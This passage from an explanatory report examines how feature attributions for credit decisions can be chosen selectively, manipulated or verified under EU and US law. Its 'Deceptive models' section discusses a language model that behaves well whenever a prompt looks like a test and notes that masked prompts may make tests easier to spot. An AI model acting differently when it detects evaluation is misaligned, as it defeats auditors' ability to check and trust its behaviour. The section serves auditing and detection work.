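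An expert appointed by that court wanted the firm to disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also have had to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check its answer.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a list of every computational step is not enough. It also has to let people understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the system used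 their data.

An attribution could easily fail this requirement, for example if the baseline has the same age as the customer. The expert's list would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to compare each factor's points with other points to identify the main reasons.

The Court did suggest that a national court could find it sufficient to explain how far a change in a person's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, and a company can find one by running the model on altered data, without choosing a baseline. But there may be several counterfactuals for the same decision. In the loan example at the start, a typical debt or a typical income alone would have led to approval. The Court didn't specify which of these the lender should mention.

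A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A regulator that has the formula and the data could also recompute an attribution.

The right covers credit agencies as well as lenders. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

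SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarizes two newer EU laws that add similar rights. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers request a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also request human intervention and a review of the decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, while the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on it.

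None of these provisions specifies an attribution method, a baseline or a reference distribution. "Main elements" raises the same problem as "principal reasons", and EU law does not include the two examples that the CFPB gives. A lender could give quite different explanations of the same refusal and still comply with the wording. A customer who doubted one of them would have to argue from the law's purpose, which is to let people contest the decision.

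### US regulators and Colorado in late 2026

In April 2026, the US CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as Shanklin and colleagues report. Under that test, a lender could violate the regulation through a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and they must still give reasons for denials.

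The change affects which attributions matter under the federal regulation. Interventional values detect direct use of a protected characteristic, so they still bear on different treatment. The effects test used to cover unequal results that arise through other features.

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The same article reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. A denial notice can't resolve the Federal Reserve's concern, because it may correctly list "rental history" as a reason without showing whether rental history stands in for ethnicity.

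Colorado has taken a different approach in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The applicant with the wrong utilization figure could then find the error even if the notice named only late payments and credit applications. Access to the data doesn't depend on a baseline, but applicants with accurate records won't learn from it why the bank refused them.

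## Who can exploit the choice of method, and what limits them

Neither US nor EU law requires one particular comparison, so a lender could compute several attributions of a refusal and send the applicant the one it prefers, without falsifying any numbers. A provider could also alter the model so that its attributions look harmless, and a model could itself behave differently when someone tests it. A safeguard against one of these may not protect against the others.

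### Twelve attributions of one refusal

Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent chance of repayment for applicants with a low income and high debt. A high income adds 20 percentage points and low debt adds 30. The lender approves anyone at 45 percent or above, so it refuses an applicant with a low income and high debt, but would have approved them with either a high income or low debt.

The lender can compare this applicant with all applicants, with those at the same branch, or with those who wanted the same kind of loan. Out of every ten people in each group, let the numbers be:

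| Reference population | Neither advantage | High income only | Low debt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Same branch | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Same kind of loan | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

For each of the three groups, the lender can compute interventional or observational Shapley values and can explain either the estimate or the decision, which makes 12 possible attributions. Each cell below gives the attribution to income, then the attribution to debt, in percentage points of the estimate or of the approval rate.

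| Reference population | Estimate, interventional | Estimate, observational | Decision, interventional | Decision, observational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −14, −15 | −15.5, −13.5 | −50, −30 | −53, −27 |
| Same branch | −12, −15 | −12, −15 | −45, −35 | −45, −35 |
| Same kind of loan | −14, −9 | −13.6, −9.4 | −60, −20 | −59, −21 |

Debt is the main reason in three cells of the table and income in the other nine. Income and debt are independent at the branch, so the value function makes no difference there and the twelve cells contain only ten different attributions, all of which are correct.

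A lender that wants to keep attention off income, perhaps because income could act as a proxy for sex, can report one of the three attributions that put debt first. An auditor who wants to show that income decided the case can choose from nine that support this. Both could describe their method truthfully without mentioning the attributions they discarded.

A convenient attribution is much easier to find when there are a dozen to choose from. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of ranking a particular feature first, the chance that at least one would do so is 72 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because attributions of the same decision tend to agree more than independent ones would. But even two options can be enough, as Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed with its two groups of near-passing applicants.

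*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists other ways to choose an explanation without changing the model. A provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random sampling until the result is convenient. The provider might want to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or raise its profits. Switching methods between applicants would be the easiest of these to notice, because a chart of attributions looks very different from a counterfactual.

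### How hard selective reporting is to detect

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher on the criterion the provider is supposed to follow. In its example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her sex to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age.

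The counterfactual that changes her sex needs two changes and the other needs three, so the first is better if the criterion is the number of changes. The other is slightly better if the criterion is distance from the original applicant, 1.025 against 1.044 after rescaling. A lender that wants to hide the role of sex can look at both, choose the second, and then announce that its criterion was distance.

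An experiment with US census data tested whether an auditor would notice a hypothetical provider avoiding counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimize the number of changed features, an auditor with the code, the model and the random seeds found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 explanations changed more features than necessary. If 8 percent of all cases are like this, a random sample of ten has a 43 percent chance of missing them all, and an auditor needs 36 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When the provider claimed to minimize distance instead, ten cases were enough to expose the manipulation.

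Scoring the quality of the explanations doesn't solve the problem. In 25 of 100 paired runs with different random seeds, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. The software stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so a narrower search can find one that changes fewer features.

The discussion above concerns counterfactuals, for which cherry-picking is defined relative to a criterion. Cherry-picking is harder to define for attributions because no general criterion ranks one reference population above another. A lender that picks a convenient population therefore breaks no rule unless someone has already specified which question the attribution must answer.

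Providers can also choose between models. *X Hacking* (2024) studies analysts who search through many defensible models for one whose SHAP values support the conclusion they want. It notes that standard automated training software may not find such a model in a reasonable time, and that it can be hard to decide which models are equally defensible.

### Explanations between parties with opposing interests

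Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the freedom to choose an explanation method defeats the purpose of a legal duty to explain. Post-hoc explanations are computed after the decision, usually for a model too complex to read directly. Everyone wants the most informative explanation in a cooperative context, such as a team fixing its own model. But in an adversarial context, such as a disputed loan refusal, the lender gains from an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

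They argue that applicants need explanations to contest decisions or do better next time, and that only a true explanation helps with either. But they also argue that a complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so the provider can choose among many plausible explanations, and outsiders have no objective ground for rejecting the one it picks.

Several experiments support the last step. For one person in a toy data set with two groups, changing the reference population from the person's own group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94 percent of patients, but their SHAP values could differ considerably even for those patients. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a 96 percent accurate model were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained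 on random labels, so an applicant who saw only such an explanation could hardly tell whether the model had learned anything.

Bordt and colleagues add that checking an explanation requires access to the model, and that an examiner with such access should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing outcomes for men and women on a data set she chooses. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give providers discretion over explanations has to forbid complex models and require simple ones that people can read, although they know of no research on whether providers could also manipulate explanations of simple models.

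Some defenses of post-hoc explanations do not address this conflict of interest. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), for example, argues that such methods can produce scientific knowledge if researchers treat them as approximations and test them rigorously. Bordt and colleagues would largely agree, because they exempt scientific discovery from their criticism.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* argues that a simplified explanation can be truthful if the details it omits are irrelevant to the case. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the attraction between molecules but still correctly explains many events. This weakens the argument that no explanation is true because none is complete. When an applicant disputes a loan refusal, however, the lender decides which details are irrelevant.

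A better reply follows from how the twelve attributions were calculated. Once the model, reference population, value function, output scale and list of features are fixed, only one Shapley attribution is correct, and anyone with the necessary access can recompute it. The ambiguity comes from those choices, which a regulator could make instead of the provider. The purposes of the law also give some grounds for choosing. For example, they support comparing refused applicants with people who narrowly passed.

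Explanations are still needed alongside direct tests, because most applicants cannot query the model and US lenders must state their principal reasons whatever an examiner finds. The argument of Bordt and colleagues is therefore strong against explanations whose terms the provider sets. It is weaker when someone else sets the terms, although the provider still chooses which of many equally accurate models to use.

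In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR and wrote that the CJEU would have to settle the matter. The court's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* recognized such a right but did not specify what comparison an explanation should use, so the technical objection Bordt and colleagues raised still applies.

### Altered models

According to the survey by Goethals and colleagues, developers can alter a biased model so that common attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, don't reveal the bias. Recomputing the attributions doesn't help an auditor, because the provider's figures are correct for the altered model. The auditor has to examine the model's decisions on applicants who resemble real ones.

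### Deceptive models

A language model might answer differently when a prompt looks like a test than it does in ordinary use. For an auditor's purposes, such a model is deceptive, whatever caused the behavior.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that a model may respond differently to a slightly altered prompt even if its attribution for the original test prompt is reassuring. But the theorem does not show that training tends to produce deceptive models, or that a model could manipulate its own attributions.

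A model would have difficulty manipulating its own attribution. The auditor computes the attribution from the model's outputs or gradients, so the model cannot simply output a false one. For a method that removes words, the model would have to detect that the altered prompts belong to one test. It would also need information about what replaces the missing words, which comparison the auditor uses and which output is measured. Its outputs would then have to add up to the desired attribution, although the runs are normally separate and share no memory. For gradient methods, changing the answer would not be enough, because the gradients depend on how the model computes it.

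A deceptive model can mislead an auditor without any of this by behaving well whenever a prompt looks like a test. The attribution may then describe that behavior accurately but reveal nothing about ordinary use. Attribution methods that mask or remove words might also make a test easier to recognize, since most users wouldn't write such prompts.

An attribution could expose the deception if the auditor chose the right comparison prompt. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request only because the prompt mentions an evaluation. The refusal is attributed entirely to that mention if the comparison prompt is the same except for leaving it out, and not at all if every comparison prompt also mentions an evaluation. An auditor who already suspects those words can simply delete them and run the model again, but it is harder to find a cue that nobody has thought of.

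Experiments on language models from 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence about deceptive models. Xie and Al-Moubayed's tests of GPT-2 Small and the biases reported in *Explanation Bias is a Product* show that attributions can fail without any deception. Neither study involved a model that behaves differently when tested, so they do not show how often a deceptive model would escape notice.

Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. A model that writes a long answer has no single output to explain, and researchers must decide whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole document. Methods that need many runs or gradient computations also take a great deal of computing power on the largest models.

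### Settling the question in advance

The simplest protection against selective reporting is to write down the question, the reference population, the value function and the output scale before anyone computes an attribution. In the loan example, this leaves one attribution instead of twelve. The record should also cover the grouping of features, the random seeds and the number of reasons to report, because each can change which reasons are reported.

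Such a record constrains an auditor more than a provider. An auditor who has not yet seen the model cannot know which reference population will give the desired result, but a provider can try all twelve combinations on past applicants before committing to the one it prefers. The commitment still prevents the provider from choosing a different comparison for each applicant, but someone else should make the choice. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting standards for each field, such as banking, and either having the provider declare random seeds in advance or combining results from several seeds. They warn that an auditor who reproduces an explanation still doesn't know whether the provider tried and discarded others.

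Another option is to report several references side by side. For the estimate and interventional values, the main reason is debt for two of the three populations and income for the third, so the reader can see that the order is not reliable. In the full table, income and debt both counted against the applicant in all twelve attributions, so a notice that listed both without ranking them would be safe from selective reporting here.

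However, using several references can still hide a feature's influence. If everyone in every comparison group is the applicant's age, the interventional values for age will be zero in all of them. A notice with a dozen attributions would also be of little use to most applicants, so this safeguard suits audits better than notices.

### Testing the feature directly

An auditor can avoid choosing a reference by changing a feature and rerunning the model. For the refused applicant, a high income raises the estimate from 30 to 50, and a low debt raises it to 60. Both results are above the cutoff of 45, and neither depends on the choice of population or value function.

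Changing one entry in an application and comparing the model's decisions is the best protection when the question is whether that change would alter the decision. This test also works on an altered model, provided the auditor uses realistic applications and the answers come from the model that makes the decisions. A complete application with one changed entry is also less likely to be recognized as a test than a prompt with missing words.

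Direct tests don't rank the reasons, though. Either change would have led to approval, so the lender can't use the tests to decide which reason to list first in a notice. The tests also don't identify proxies, and testing every combination of many features can take too many runs.

### A checklist for reports

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone who publishes attributions should report. They illustrate the list with an imaginary credit model:

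| Item | What to report | Their credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and exact output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any rescaling for display | 14 columns of data |
| 3 | Baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 training records |
| 4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional |
| 5 | Path, or how the method samples sets of features | Exact algorithm for trees |
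| 6 | Axioms that hold and fail | The Shapley axioms hold |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| 8 | Whether the attributions change when the weights or labels are random | Similarity below 0.1 with random weights |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

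A reader could use the first five items to identify which of the twelve attributions a lender had reported and, with access to the model and data, to compute the other eleven. The list also helps when methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and then measuring the approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

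The checklist's own example shows how it can mislead even when completed. The calculation has no sampling error once the 1,000 records are fixed, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. The ninth entry also omits the measure of stability that the item requires.

A lender could honestly complete all ten items of Sarpong and Commey's proposed checklist for whichever attribution it liked best, because no item covers when the lender chose its method or how many others it tried. Both questions would be worth adding. No professional body has ratified the checklist as a standard.

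### How far attributions can move when the model changes

A provider that updates its model may want to keep using the old explanations, or may claim that a small update did not affect them. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), Lin, Covert and Lee proved limits on how much a model update can change removal-based explanations.

Suppose the outputs of the old model $f$ and the new model $f'$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The output with only some features known is an average of the model's outputs, so it also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such values and therefore changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the same limit applies to it. For all $d$ features together, this gives

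$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon.$$

In the table of twelve attributions, the first cell gives −14 for income and −15 for debt. If an update changes each estimate by at most 0.2 points, each attribution moves by at most 0.4 points and debt still ranks first. If estimates can change by a full point, the order may reverse.

The meaning of "never" depends on the value function. For Baseline Shapley and interventional values, the two models have to be close on every input, including impossible ones, while for observational values they only have to be close on inputs that can occur. This is why the two formulas for the matching coins had identical observational values but very different interventional ones. A provider that reports exact observational values therefore cannot change them much without changing its outputs for possible applicants.

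Observational values offer that protection, but Lin and colleagues' bound on the effect of small changes in the applicant's own data is looser for these values. When one feature is nearly a combination of the others, such a change can greatly alter which people count as similar to the applicant. Providers also have to estimate observational values in practice, while the theorem assumes exact ones.

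Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative because they rely on the worst case over all inputs. The bounds are nearly useless for yes-or-no decisions, since $\varepsilon$ equals 1 if the two models treat even one applicant differently. A small difference from the old model is also not reassuring if the old model was already misleading.

### Proof that an explanation came from the model in use

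Cryptography can prevent model swaps that queries cannot detect. *ExpProof*, a system by Yadav and colleagues, proves LIME explanations correct. It relies on a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.

The design also stops the provider from rerunning LIME until it gets a result it likes. The provider commits to one random number in advance, and the applicant supplies another. The sum of the two determines which altered inputs LIME uses, so neither side can control which ones are chosen.

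The tests used small models, either networks with two layers of 16 units or forests of five or six trees. Converting the networks' weights to a form that the proof system can handle reduced their accuracy by about 1 percentage point. A variant that explains the nearest point with a different decision took 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 for ordinary LIME.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot detect a model trained to produce innocuous explanations. Detecting one would require a proof of how the provider trained it. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used type of boosted-tree model. The proofs show that a private model came from a public training procedure and a committed data set, so a provider cannot substitute a hand-made model. They do not show that the data were suitable, and a proof of correct computation would be equally valid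 for a deceptive model.

Language models are still too large for this to be practical. *zkComposer* (2026) measured one system that took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response (a token is a word or part of a word) on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating the response took less than a tenth of a second. *ExpProof* ran its models on 300 altered inputs per explanation. If proving time grew in proportion, proving 300 such responses would take about 12 hours. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and concluded that the technique still needs research and development.

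A bank could instead prove a fact about its decisions. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes a system for proving fair-lending statistics without revealing the underlying data. Such a proof needs no baseline, but someone still has to choose the statistic. According to the same paper, the usual way to prove compliance without disclosing data is trusted hardware, which runs the bank's calculation in a sealed part of a processor and certifies what it ran. The examiner then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.
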